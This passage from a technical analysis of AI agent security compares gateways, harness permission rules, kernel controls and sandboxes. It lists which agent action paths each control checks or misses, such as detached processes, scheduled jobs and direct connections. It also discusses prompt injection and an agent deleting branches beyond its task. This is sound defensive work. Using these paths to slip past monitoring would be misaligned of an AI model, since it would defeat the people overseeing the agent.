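In their survey, Shi and colleagues argue that checking a single step in its current context fails because a harmless action, such as listing a directory, may prepare for a harmful one. Looking further ahead would require simulating the rest of the run, which leads back to the halting problem. For filters against prompt injection, they use Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. They regard "this input makes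 the agent depart from its intended behaviour" as such a property, so they conclude that no perfect filter exists.

The proof works equally well for ordinary programs. The agent in step 4 could be replaced with a short script that simulates the program and then deletes a file, without changing anything else. Trail of Bits makes the general point that such limits only mean we can't automatically prove every program correct, which compilers have never needed to do. The theorem therefore can't explain why agents are harder to review than payroll software. A reviewer of payroll software has to judge one program, which its developers probably wrote so that others could follow it. An agent's harness is also readable code, but the agent's actions are chosen by a model whose billions of numbers nobody can read in that way.

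The premises also describe an idealised agent. A real agent has a limited prompt and usually a limit on time or tool calls, and no current model would simulate an arbitrary program without error for as long as the proof requires. If the agent's memory, inputs and running time are strictly limited, the question is decidable in principle, because someone could try every input. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of only 100 tokens, so a reviewer could not try them all even if the theorem were false.

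Analysers of ordinary code cope with undecidability by over-approximating. They may answer "possibly unsafe" about a safe program, since the theorem rules out only a verifier that is never wrong. They also handle some language features imperfectly. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) lists reflection, where a program chooses a function by name while running, among the features that threaten an analysis's guarantee. The dictionary of tools in the harness therefore poses a familiar kind of problem, and companies have found imperfect analysis worth having for decades. But over-approximation is useful only if the cautious answer still excludes something. For an agent with a shell tool, the cautious answer is that it might do anything the shell can do, which is correct but which the administrator already knew.

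The most useful reply is that an enforced boundary can limit what an agent does without predicting what it will try. If the operating system blocks the deletion in step 4, it doesn't matter whether the simulated program stops. Likewise, a check that runs before every action doesn't have to predict the deletion when the agent lists the directory, because the deletion will be checked separately. If the harm lies in the sequence of actions, as when an agent reads a customer's data and then sends an email, the check needs a record of what the agent read, but it still doesn't have to predict anything.

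*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies this idea to the list of tools that the model receives. Each tool has a contract that specifies what must be true before it runs, what it produces, how risky it is and which authorisations it needs. At each step, a program finds a path from the current state to the goal, penalising risky tools so that it favours a safer path where one exists. The model receives a risky tool only if the tool is on that path and the state already contains the required authorisations. For example, an agent that has to summarise an email never receives the tool for sending one. If the task is to send an email, the agent receives that tool only after a trusted source has confirmed the recipient.

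On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, and then with seven hosted models, this defence removed the high-risk calls that planted instructions had targeted, while the agents still completed tasks that needed authorisation. The result depends on the harness refusing any tool outside the list and on text from untrusted sources never being able to set an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu deliberately let untrusted text set authorisations, the defence failed. They also say that it doesn't prevent bad arguments to an authorised tool or misuse after authorisation, so an agent with permission to send an email can still put the wrong things in it.

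The theorem therefore does not apply to a boundary, which determines only which effects are possible. Whether a possible effect is within the task scope remains a judgement, which companies may give to a person or a classifier while the agent runs.

### What static analysis finds in the harness

The harness is ordinary code and has bugs like any other software. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that runs on the user's own machine and can use the shell, files, browser and stored credentials. They examined the code that builds prompts, interprets the model's replies, calls tools, writes to memory and checks permissions. Even when the model refuses every dangerous request, bugs in this code may put the user at risk. For example, a permission check might run only after the action it was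 supposed to stop.

They started with 602 security advisories that the project published between January and May 2026, and kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable JavaScript or TypeScript code. They wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries from the 229 advisories published before April, then tested them once on the 217 later ones.

| Analyser | Later advisories detected with existing rules | With the added rules |
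|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Semgrep's existing rules had mostly targeted conventional web applications. One gap was symlink following, where a program follows a link in the file system to a place it should not touch. The existing rules detected none of the 15 advisories about this flaw, and the added rules detected 13. The added rules performed within four percentage points as well on later advisories as on earlier ones, which suggests that they cover recurring mistakes and not just the cases that inspired them.

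The detection rates are generous, however, because Zhang and colleagues counted an advisory as detected if the analyser flagged anything in any file that the eventual fix changed, even if the flag had nothing to do with the vulnerability. They chose this measure because fixes often move code around, and they acknowledge that it may over-count. A rule that flags a lot of code will sometimes flag the right file by chance, but how much this inflates the rates is unclear.

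On the full repository of 16,433 files, Semgrep's rules produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL's produced 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 from each and judged that only 6 of the 50 matched the weakness the rule described, a precision of 12%. For a simple random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 24%, but this sample was spread across rules, so it may not represent the total well. Spending five minutes on each of Semgrep's findings would take about 290 hours. All six valid findings came from narrow rules and none came from the rules that produced the most findings, so a company could start with the narrow rules.

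Some false alarms arose because many rules treat a variable as untrusted if its name contains a word such as "input". In OpenClaw, such variables often held trusted values. More precise tracking was not readily available, since 21 of CodeQL's 104 built-in queries each failed to finish within four hours on this repository.

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, also found that a dangerous operation alone is weak evidence of risk. Three tools may contain the same call that runs a command, but one passes the agent's text straight to it, another first replaces that text with a constant, and a third checks the text against an allowlist. Across 67 agent repositories, Cui's analyser located 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that outside data could influence 41% of them, and a possible safeguard for 13%. Cui then tried to reproduce 22 behaviours. Twenty had effective safeguards under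 the conditions tested, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one awaited disclosure. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a vulnerability rate, but they suggest that sensitive operations should not be counted as flaws.

Static analysis can also reveal a missing limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops in which an agent could repeat a costly or state-changing action without an effective limit. A reviewer can see in the code whether the programmer wrote a limit, but not how many times the model would repeat the loop.

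Rules do worst on mistakes that look like correct code. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, even the extended Semgrep rules detected only 37.5% of advisories about incomplete denylists (lists of forbidden items with something missing), and the extended CodeQL rules detected only 50%. Nothing in the code shows that an item is missing unless someone has specified what the list should contain. Task scope is a harder case of the same problem, because only the user knows the specification, and it changes with every request.

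### Joining code analysis to sandboxes

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Brown University propose analysing the tools rather than the model, because an agent chooses a tool by its description, which may be wrong. In their example, a tool is described as writing content to a file, but its code also sends the length of the content to a metrics service. A user working on a confidential project might not want any such message to leave the machine.

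Before anyone uses a tool, the system runs static analysis on the tool's code to find effects such as writing a file or opening a network connection, and produces a short list of them. The agent's client receives this list when it connects to the tool server. For each call, the client compares the list with a policy for the task. A policy might allow the agent to write only to the workspace folder and forbid it to use the network while it is handling sensitive code.

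The analysis can establish that the tool writes files, but not where, because the model chooses the path when it calls the tool. A policy based on analysis alone would have to reject the tool, since a path might lie outside the workspace. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the path against the policy when the tool writes. A second analysis confirms that the developer wrapped every effect the policy doesn't otherwise allow, and that no code tampers with the policy before it reaches the sandbox. The model's choice of call remains unpredictable, but the effects any call can have are now known and limited by the policy.

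The researchers tested a prototype on three scenarios with a real tool server: writing configuration files, working on confidential code and publishing a project. Each scenario had one version in which the agent did what the user intended and another in which something went wrong, such as an API key ending up in the published project. The researchers recorded sessions with Claude models and replayed them under four arrangements.

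| Arrangement | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases chosen by the designers show that the mechanism can work, but Adam and colleagues call the results preliminary. The model was replayed, so it couldn't look for another route after a refusal. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make analysis easier. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, and Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections for those. The code analysis doesn't cover shell commands, databases or web services. The sandbox restricts network traffic only by domain, so it can't allow an agent to read a social media post while stopping it from publishing one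 on the same site. The client also needs proof that a remote server is running the code that the developer analysed.

The larger assumption is that a correct policy for each call already exists. In the publishing scenario, someone or something has to recognise that the file contains a key and that the user would not want to publish it. In the prototype, an "oracle" stands in for the person or model that writes the policies. The design can enforce the scope of a task, which a fixed permission list cannot do, but someone or something else must first state that scope.

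### How much testing can show

A team can test an agent without understanding the model by running it many times and counting the bad actions. Suppose the team runs 300 independent trials and sees none. If the true rate of bad actions per run is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 1%. An agent with a higher rate would produce at least one bad action in more than 95% of such 300-trial tests. With more trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

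| Trials with no bad action | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) | Bad actions a day still possible at 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper bounds. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the team can't determine it from a clean test. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without a bad action. Over 1,000 production runs, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one bad action (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). At 10,000 runs a day, it would average ten bad actions a day.

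The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same prompt usually aren't. If a team writes 30 tasks and runs each one ten times, it has 300 runs but only 30 different inputs. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the nine repeats of each task add no information and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If its output varies, the repeats add some information, but they don't show how the model would handle a task outside those 30.

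Even 300 different tasks support the bound only for tasks of the same kind. Test authors tend to write clear requests against tidy repositories, while agents in production face vague requests, broken tools, outdated documentation and text from strangers. Suppose that 2% of production runs involve a kind of document that the tests never included, and that the agent acts badly in one in ten of those runs. At 10,000 runs a day, those documents alone would lead to 20 bad actions a day, and no number of additional trials without them would reveal the problem. An attacker makes this worse by finding inputs that cause trouble and sending more of them.

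Tests of ordinary programs can miss behaviour too. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (2026) treats the function calls observed while running a program as a lower bound on its real behaviour, because the runs may not have triggered every possible call. With ordinary code, an engineer can at least look for branches the tests never reached and write a test for each. But the harness loop above has hardly any branches, and a handful of runs would cover every line.

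The count also assumes that the team recognises every bad action. If its checks catch only half of them, a clean result from 300 trials supports a bound of 2%, not 1%. The result also applies only to the agent as tested. If the provider releases a new model or someone rewrites the prompt, the old trials may still be a reasonable guide, but the team needs to run them again to get a valid bound.

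## Which actions pass a check at each layer

A check can work without predicting what an agent will do, but only if it runs before every action. In the parser task, where the company has placed its controls determines whether any of them examines the test script's upload.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined a related problem in the US Air Force, where users with legitimate access to a shared computer could run their own programs on it. A barrier around the computer would not protect against these users, because they were already inside. The defence therefore had to be in whatever controlled the running programs, and it had to limit each program to the data and other programs that its user was authorised to reach.

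Anderson calls this idea the reference monitor. Whenever a program refers to another program, a file or a device, the monitor compares the reference with a list of what the user may do. The hardware and software that implement it must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to test and analyse completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed the second requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to use a disk or a printer the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. The operating system could not serve as the check itself because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

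Anderson also writes that when a system skips the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be small and tamper-proof. In the parser task, if no control examines what the test script does, the company's security depends on the script. The script isn't tamper-proof, because it is in a repository that the agent can edit.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They offered this and their other principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

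Surapani and colleagues propose applying complete mediation to agents by checking each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. This improves on a single grant, but it is complete mediation only if everything the agent does is a tool call, and the test script's upload is not one. The same limit applies at every layer, because a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it.

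### Fifteen paths and eight placements

To find out how much each placement covers, Toyoda and colleagues sorted their 15 paths for an agent's actions into nine families.

| Family | Paths |
|---|---|
| In-process | A tool that changes only the harness's own memory; a tool in the harness that reads or writes a file, or opens a connection, itself |
| Spawned processes | A program that the harness starts and waits for; a program that keeps running after the tool call has returned |
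| Network egress | A direct outgoing connection; a request to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on it or passes it on |
| Remote tool-server call | An MCP request sent over HTTP, the protocol of the web |
| Local tool-server call | A request over input and output pipes to a server the harness started; the same request over another local channel |
| Nested tool-server call | A tool inside the harness that itself calls a tool server |
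| Delegation | Work handed to another agent |
| Deferred execution | A job handed to a scheduler or a background service |
| Outside tool dispatch | A harness acting on the model's text without a tool call; an MCP request other than a tool call, such as reading a document; a request from a tool server back to the harness |

Some of these paths look alike but need different checks. A test program that finishes before the tool call returns is still within the call that the harness approved. If a program keeps running after the call returns, its later operations fall outside that call and get no new check. A scheduled job is even further from the approved call, because a service outside the harness's process tree runs it.

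The researchers then defined eight placements based on existing products and research systems. One is a bare harness with no control. Three others put a gateway between the harness and its tool servers. In the first, the gateway handles only the servers reached over HTTP. The second adds a network filter that blocks all other outgoing traffic, and the third keeps that filter but has the gateway handle local servers too. Three more are inside the harness: its own permission rules, those rules plus a gateway, and a policy engine that runs where the harness dispatches tool calls. The last is the kernel.

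Each combination of path and placement has an expected outcome. An action counts as checked if it crosses the control's decision point, bypassed if it crosses none, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as the network filter, stops it. Some outcomes are conditional because they depend on how a company has connected the parts. The table groups paths that have the same outcomes and leaves out placements that add little to the comparison.

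| Paths | Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | Harness permission rules | Kernel position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP tool-server call | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool-server calls (2 paths) | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that changes only memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Program the harness starts and waits for | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
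| Direct outgoing connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Direct file or socket operation; local helper; program left running; request from a tool server (4 paths) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Scheduled job | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Conditional |
| Delegation to another agent | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Checked |
| Nested tool-server call; MCP request other than a tool call (2 paths) | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
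| Acting on the model's text without a tool call | Bypassed | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |

A gateway alone is certain to check only one of the 15 paths. The harness's permission rules check five. A control in the kernel could check 13, and under some conditions it could also check scheduled jobs. It can't check the remaining path, the tool that changes only the harness's memory, because that tool makes no requests to the operating system.

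Five paths cross no decision point at the gateway or the harness, the two placements below the kernel in Toyoda and colleagues' scheme. They are the scheduled job and the four paths that share a row in the table. A company that already has a gateway and harness rules therefore can't cover these paths by buying a second gateway.

"Bypassed" here means only that the runtime control made no decision about the action. Other access rules still apply, such as the storage service's check on the credential in the parser task.

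The paper concludes that combining placements below the kernel gives the control more information to inspect but adds no coverage. Its table doesn't fully support this. The table marks nested calls and non-tool MCP requests as conditional for a gateway alone, but as bypassed for harness rules plus a gateway. If the gateway can check these requests alone, it should also be able to check them when the harness has rules. The network filter also prevents direct connections, which harness rules don't cover. The conclusion does hold for the five paths that only the kernel reaches.

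The researchers classified existing systems under this scheme, mostly from documentation, and gateways formed the largest group. Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane was the only kernel-level control they found to test. A gateway is easier to install than a kernel-level control because it needs no access to the machine where the agent runs. It also receives tool calls with their arguments in readable form, which the kernel does not.

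### What the runs measured

Guardscope tests some of the table's predictions. For each placement, the researchers set up a real harness with a real control and replayed 15 actions. No language model took part, so the actions were identical in every run. Before each run with a control in place, the test software sent one action that the policy had to refuse, and started the run only if the control refused the action and recorded the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that missed everything.

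A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine. The researchers treated the control's log as a claim to check against the sensor's record. If a control reported denying an action, they confirmed that the action had left no trace in the kernel. This is a good design because a product's log cannot list actions that the product never received.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, some over HTTP and some to a local server. Two were direct network connections. The remaining six were file writes, process starts and reads of credentials.

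| Placement tested | Seven tool calls | Two direct connections | Six other operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Same gateway, other traffic blocked | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
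| Harness rules, with or without a gateway | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Policy engine in the harness | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| ActPlane in the kernel | Bypassed | One checked, one bypassed | Checked |

With harness rules and a gateway together, all seven tool calls passed through a decision point, while the other eight actions took effect without evaluation. The gateway was the enforcement module of Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, a product in use, and the harness was Pi, which exposes the hooks the test needed. The researchers tried a second harness, OpenClaw, in one placement and got the same counts. This suggests that, at least for a gateway, placement matters more than which harness is used.

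ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one new process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one of the two network connections. Zheng and colleagues promise only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to configured hooks (points in the kernel where a control can attach). No hook covered the tool calls, and the missed connection was a documented gap. A control in the kernel could therefore reach the 13 paths if it had all the necessary hooks, but ActPlane, the only such product in the test, reached far fewer.

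Toyoda and colleagues write that the runs confirmed their predictions for the kernel as well, which is a generous reading of the results. The table marks all four tested paths as checked at the kernel position, but ActPlane checked one completely, one in part and two not at all. These results are consistent with the predictions only because the researchers treat the kernel column as an upper limit, which a low score can't contradict. The sensor, which also sits in the kernel, supports the column better because it registered the tool calls that ActPlane missed. But its records were easy to match because the test fixed in advance which file or address each action would touch, and a company running an agent has no such list.

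The harness rules and ActPlane each checked seven different actions, so between them they checked 14 of the 15, all but one network connection. The network filter stopped both connections in the gateway runs, so a company with all three might expect to check 14 actions and prevent the last. Nobody has run the three together, and this estimate assumes that the separate runs are comparable. That is plausible because the 15 actions were the same, but the kernel run used a different type of server. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions tested, so a company might not be able to install it on its machines.

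None of these fractions estimates coverage in real use. If an agent made 90 tool calls and ten direct file operations in a day, harness rules with the same reach would check 90% of its actions instead of 47%. If it did most of its work through long scripts, the share of operations checked one by one could be tiny. Counting paths has the same weakness, because a path an agent uses every minute counts as much as one it never uses.

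The count of 15 paths is a matter of judgement. The researchers drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, one from Z.ai and one from OpenAI. Each side proposed paths separately and criticised the other's list until they agreed. AI agents also helped analyse existing products and set up the tests, and people checked the results. The agreement doesn't prove that the list is complete, and another team might divide the same possibilities into 12 paths or 20.

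### What counts as a check

According to the table, harness rules check a program that the harness starts and waits for. One result seems to contradict this, because process starts went unchecked in every run with harness rules.

The likely explanation is how Toyoda and colleagues classify the actions. They say their test covers only four paths: HTTP tool calls, local tool calls, direct connections, and operations that the harness process issues directly. A process start is not a tool-server call or a connection, so it must belong to the last group, which the harness issues without a tool call passing through the usual dispatch. They never say so, but no other reading fits their list. If this reading is right, there is no contradiction, but the table's prediction about ordinary subprocesses is also untested. That prediction is important for coding agents, which often work by running shell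 commands.

The prediction also uses a broad definition of what a check covers. When the harness approves the command that starts a script, the table counts everything the script does before it returns as covered by that approval, even if the script writes a hundred files that were never checked against any rule. Direct network connections are an exception, and the table lists them as a separate path even when a subprocess opens them. In the parser task, the results file therefore counts as checked at the harness and the upload counts as bypassed, although the harness examined neither.

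The table is instead strict about file operations inside the harness, which it marks as bypassed under harness rules. Its example is the built-in tools for reading, writing and editing files in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. University of Vermont guidance for Claude Code users there, updated in August 2026, says instead that permission rules govern these tools and that Claude Code evaluates the rules before a tool runs. Toyoda and colleagues classified Claude Code from its documentation and ran other harnesses, so their measurements don't show which description is correct.

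If the university's description is right, the harness checks a request to edit a file in Claude Code. For those tools, the harness column rises from five paths to six, and the number of paths that only the kernel reaches falls from five to four. If a check must examine the file operation itself and not just the request, the strict answer holds, but then the harness doesn't check a subprocess's file operations either, and its column falls to four. A buyer who reads that a product "checks" an action should ask whether it examines the request or the operation that follows.

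A clear answer to that question doesn't show whether the control decides well. A gateway that every request crosses has full coverage even if its policy allows everything. Toyoda and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the quality of decisions to later work. In terms of Anderson's requirements, their test addresses whether the system always invokes the check, but not whether someone could tamper with the check or whether it is small enough to verify. Both matter for a permission system that runs inside a harness, which is a large program that also handles untrusted text.

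### Preventing actions instead of checking them

In the gateway runs, the network filter blocked all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations, an arrangement called forced egress. This blocked the two direct connections without assessing them individually, and the sensor's record confirmed that neither took effect. Forced egress is useful against a path that no policy covers.

If the parser project's results are supposed to go to the cloud storage service, the company has to put that service on the approved list. The filter then lets through anything a program sends to that address, not only the test results. The filter built into Claude Code's sandbox decides by the name of the requested host and, according to Anthropic, does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments warns that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read.

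Where a filter applies matters as much as what is on its list. GitHub's firewall for its hosted agent covers programs started through the agent's shell tool, but not MCP servers or the setup steps that a customer configures to prepare the environment. If the parser project installed its dependencies in a setup step, the firewall would not check those downloads, but it would check the test script's upload. A separate product, GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, limits which sites an agent can reach but gives it full access to the files in its container, so it does not prevent the agent from deleting them.

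The equivalent for files is an operating-system rule that blocks writing outside the project folder. NVIDIA recommends such a rule in its guidance for developers. For known sensitive locations, such as configuration directories, it advises blocking the write even if the user has approved it. Elsewhere outside the project, the user's approval may be enough. The stricter rule makes sense if an agent asks for approval many times a day, because the user may approve a write by mistake.

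Claude Code combines a check and a boundary in one product. According to Anthropic, its shell sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, and the operating system enforces the limits while a command runs. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (here, scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work) are outside the sandbox. Permission rules cover the file tools, according to the University of Vermont, and also determine whether a shell command or an MCP call may start. The test script therefore passes a permission check when it starts and then runs inside the sandbox. An MCP server is subject only to the permission check on each call.

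A company that wants the whole Claude Code process inside the boundary, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks, can use one of several other arrangements that Anthropic lists. On Windows, the shell sandbox works only inside a Linux subsystem, and commands run elsewhere are not sandboxed. Two developers on the same team may therefore have different protection with the same settings.

A control that is enforced more reliably can still have rules that are easier to override. According to the University of Vermont, users cannot reverse an administrator's refusal in the permission rules. In the sandbox, however, a rule that allows reading a file overrides one that forbids it, so users can widen their own access. The operating system reliably enforces the sandbox rules, including those that users write.

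### The parser task at each layer

Suppose the agent looks up the bug report through an HTTP tool server, edits the parser with a built-in file tool, and then runs the test script, which writes its results file and uploads it. The next table shows the derived outcomes for these steps. The kernel column assumes a control with all the necessary hooks.

| Step | Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Harness permission rules | Kernel position |
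|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the bug report | Checked | Checked | Checked as a network connection |
| Edit the parser | Bypassed | Depends on the harness | Checked |
| Start the test script | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Write the results file | Bypassed | Covered only by the approval of the script | Checked |
| Upload the results file | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

A company with only the gateway checks only the lookup, which is the step least likely to cause trouble. Harness rules add a check when the script starts. A rule that allows the agent to run tests correctly lets the script start, but it doesn't control where the script sends the results.

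The kernel column shows a check for every action, but some of those checks use little information about the action. The ticketing system is on another machine, so the local kernel handles the lookup as data leaving over a connection. If the same tool server could also delete tickets, a lookup and a deletion might look much the same at the kernel. The gateway can distinguish them because it receives the tool's name and arguments. For the upload, however, the kernel handles the connection and the gateway receives nothing.

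A company could improve the result in the last row without any kernel control by offering its test runner as an HTTP tool server. The agent's request to run tests would then pass through the gateway. The script would still write the file and upload data, but on the server's machine instead of the laptop, and the gateway still could not control either action. However, the company would choose that machine and could give it a network filter and credentials suited to running tests.

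If the laptop's outbound traffic is forced through a filter, the upload fails unless the storage service is on the approved list. Either result may be wrong for the task. The filter could block an upload that the developer wanted because the team relies on the results, or, if the service was approved for another project, it could allow an upload that this developer may not have known about.

### Systems built to check everything

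Toyoda and colleagues say that no earlier work measured the coverage of such controls against a record from the kernel. The nearest comparison is *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026), which describes a very different kind of system, an experimental operating system with a gateway for tool calls inside its kernel. Agents run in a closed environment and can reach the system only through functions the kernel provides.

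Son counted 59 paths from an agent to the system. Of these, 43 go through a check, ten only read information or touch nothing that needs protection, and six reach a protected resource without a check. All six are system calls, the low-level requests that programs make to a kernel. All 20 registered MCP tools go through the gateway. An earlier version of the paper claimed 123 paths, all of them checked, but Son withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test.

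These counts can't be compared with the 15 paths, because Son counts individual functions and system calls, while Toyoda and colleagues count kinds of route. Son's counts also come from a single author testing their own system. In both cases, though, the tool calls are covered and the gaps are in the operations beneath them. The withdrawn claim suggests how easily a designer can overestimate coverage before listing every path, even in an operating system written for the purpose. Son's gateway also shows that a control in the kernel can receive tool calls. It does so because the operating system was built to pass them through the kernel as tool calls, which Linux and Windows do not do.

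*AgentBouncer* (2026) works with ordinary system calls and tries to supply the missing context. It intercepts each call a running tool makes and evaluates it before the kernel carries it out, so a refused operation never takes effect. The paper contrasts this with systems that react only after an event, when the file may already be gone. A prepared profile handles routine requests. For the rest, a language model receives the task and the tool call and judges whether the operation is necessary and safe. If the test script in the parser task tried to upload its results, the system could stop the upload and let the tests finish.

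Asking a model about every system call would be slow, so AgentBouncer stores the answers and reuses them for the rest of the run. The model can also extend an approval, for example from one file to everything in the folder that contains it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to examine this kind of shortcut sceptically. Each later access still goes through the decision point, so a coverage test would count it as checked. But the stored answer was given earlier in the task, perhaps for a different file, and the agent may since have read something that changed what it is trying to do.

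## What security records show of an action, and whose name it carries

Several systems may record the test script's upload even if no control checks it. The harness logs the command that started the script, the laptop logs a new connection, and the storage service logs a request. If the security team asks about the upload a week later, an analyst has to work out from these records what happened and who was behind it.

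A security record conveys what an action meant if a reader can tell from it what the action did and to what. "Deleted the branch `parser-old`" meets this standard, but "sent 412 bytes to a code-hosting site" does not, although both may describe the same event. A record can meet this standard and still name the wrong actor. If an agent deleted the branch with a developer's token, the code host's entry describes the deletion in full but attributes it to the developer. An entry from the laptop's kernel might identify the agent's process but show only the address it contacted.

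### One file read in four records

Toyoda and colleagues compare what a control can inspect at each position, using a read of the file `/data/r.txt` as the example.

| Position | What it can inspect about the read | Activity from unrelated programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The request body, with the tool name `read_file` and the path, plus the message headers | Little |
| Harness permission rules | The tool name, the path and the turn of the conversation | Little |
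| Policy engine in the harness | The text value `/data/r.txt`, without the tool name or session | Little |
| Kernel | A file-open operation on `/data/r.txt`, with the process and its parent | A lot |

All four rows include the path, but they differ in what else they record. An analyst can use the harness's record to find the relevant turn of the conversation and see what the user had asked for. The kernel's record identifies only a process, which might be the harness, a test script or a backup program. To link the operation to a tool call, the analyst has to match the kernel's record with one from a higher layer.

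Toyoda and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering more paths and inspecting more meaning. The kernel fits this pattern, since it covers the most paths and inspects the least meaning, but some other positions do not. The harness rules cover more paths than a gateway for HTTP tool servers and can also use the conversation. The policy engine covers the same paths as the harness rules but can inspect less, according to their table. (In the text, they write that the engine can inspect arguments that permission rules cannot, which conflicts with the table.) The amount of meaning a company can inspect therefore falls mainly when it moves from the harness down to the kernel.

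A file read is also an easy example because the path gives most of the relevant information. For the upload in the parser task, the harness records the script's name and the kernel records a network address, which may belong to a storage provider with thousands of customers. The storage service has the most informative record because storing the file required its name and location.

Security records do not establish why an agent acted. OpenAI suggests combining gateway records of what the agent attempted, endpoint records of the machine's state at the time, and harness records, which can often help explain the purpose. That explanation is largely text the model wrote. It is useful evidence, but planted instructions that steered the agent may also have shaped its account of the action.

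### Patterns, content and baselines

Most detection tools never receive that explanation. They apply one of three tests to the activity itself, and many products combine them.

Endpoint detection looks mainly for known bad patterns, such as a word processor starting a command shell. Data-loss prevention looks for sensitive content, such as card numbers. Behavioural anomaly detection builds a baseline from a user's or machine's past activity and flags departures from it.

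An agent can pass all three tests while working outside its task. Suppose the agent that deleted branches in Anthropic's incident log used Git, the standard program for managing code, with a developer's valid token. Git is on every developer's machine and matches no bad pattern. Deleting a branch sends out no customer data. Developers delete branches every week, so the baseline includes deletions. The deletion was wrong only because it went beyond what the developer had asked for, and none of the tests takes the request into account.

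The baseline also loses precision when a person and an agent share an account. Suppose a tool raises an alarm when the number of files an account opens in an hour is more than three standard deviations above its average. If a developer opens an average of 40 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 15, the threshold is 85. When an agent starts searching repositories under the same account, the average rises to 400 and the standard deviation to 300. At first the tool raises alarms constantly. Once it has adjusted, the threshold is 1,300, and someone could copy a thousand personnel files in an hour without crossing it. Separate baselines for the developer and the agent would avoid this, but the tool can maintain them only if the records show which of the two opened each file.

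### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, ten of them outside the task, and a detector flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The detector would correctly flag nine calls and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the remaining 99,990. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal:

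| False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Judging whole tasks instead of single calls helps too. If the 100,000 calls belong to 2,000 tasks and the ten bad calls fall in ten different tasks, a detector with the original error rates per task would raise nine real alarms and about 20 false ones. But the detector has to make one judgement per task, because if it judged every call separately, a normal task of 50 calls would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

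The 90% detection rate is generous for a tool that has no information about the agent's task. If out-of-scope calls look just like ordinary ones, the tool flags both at the same rate. If that rate is 1%, it would catch one out-of-scope call every ten days and raise about 10,000 false alarms in the same period.

### What conventional tools still catch

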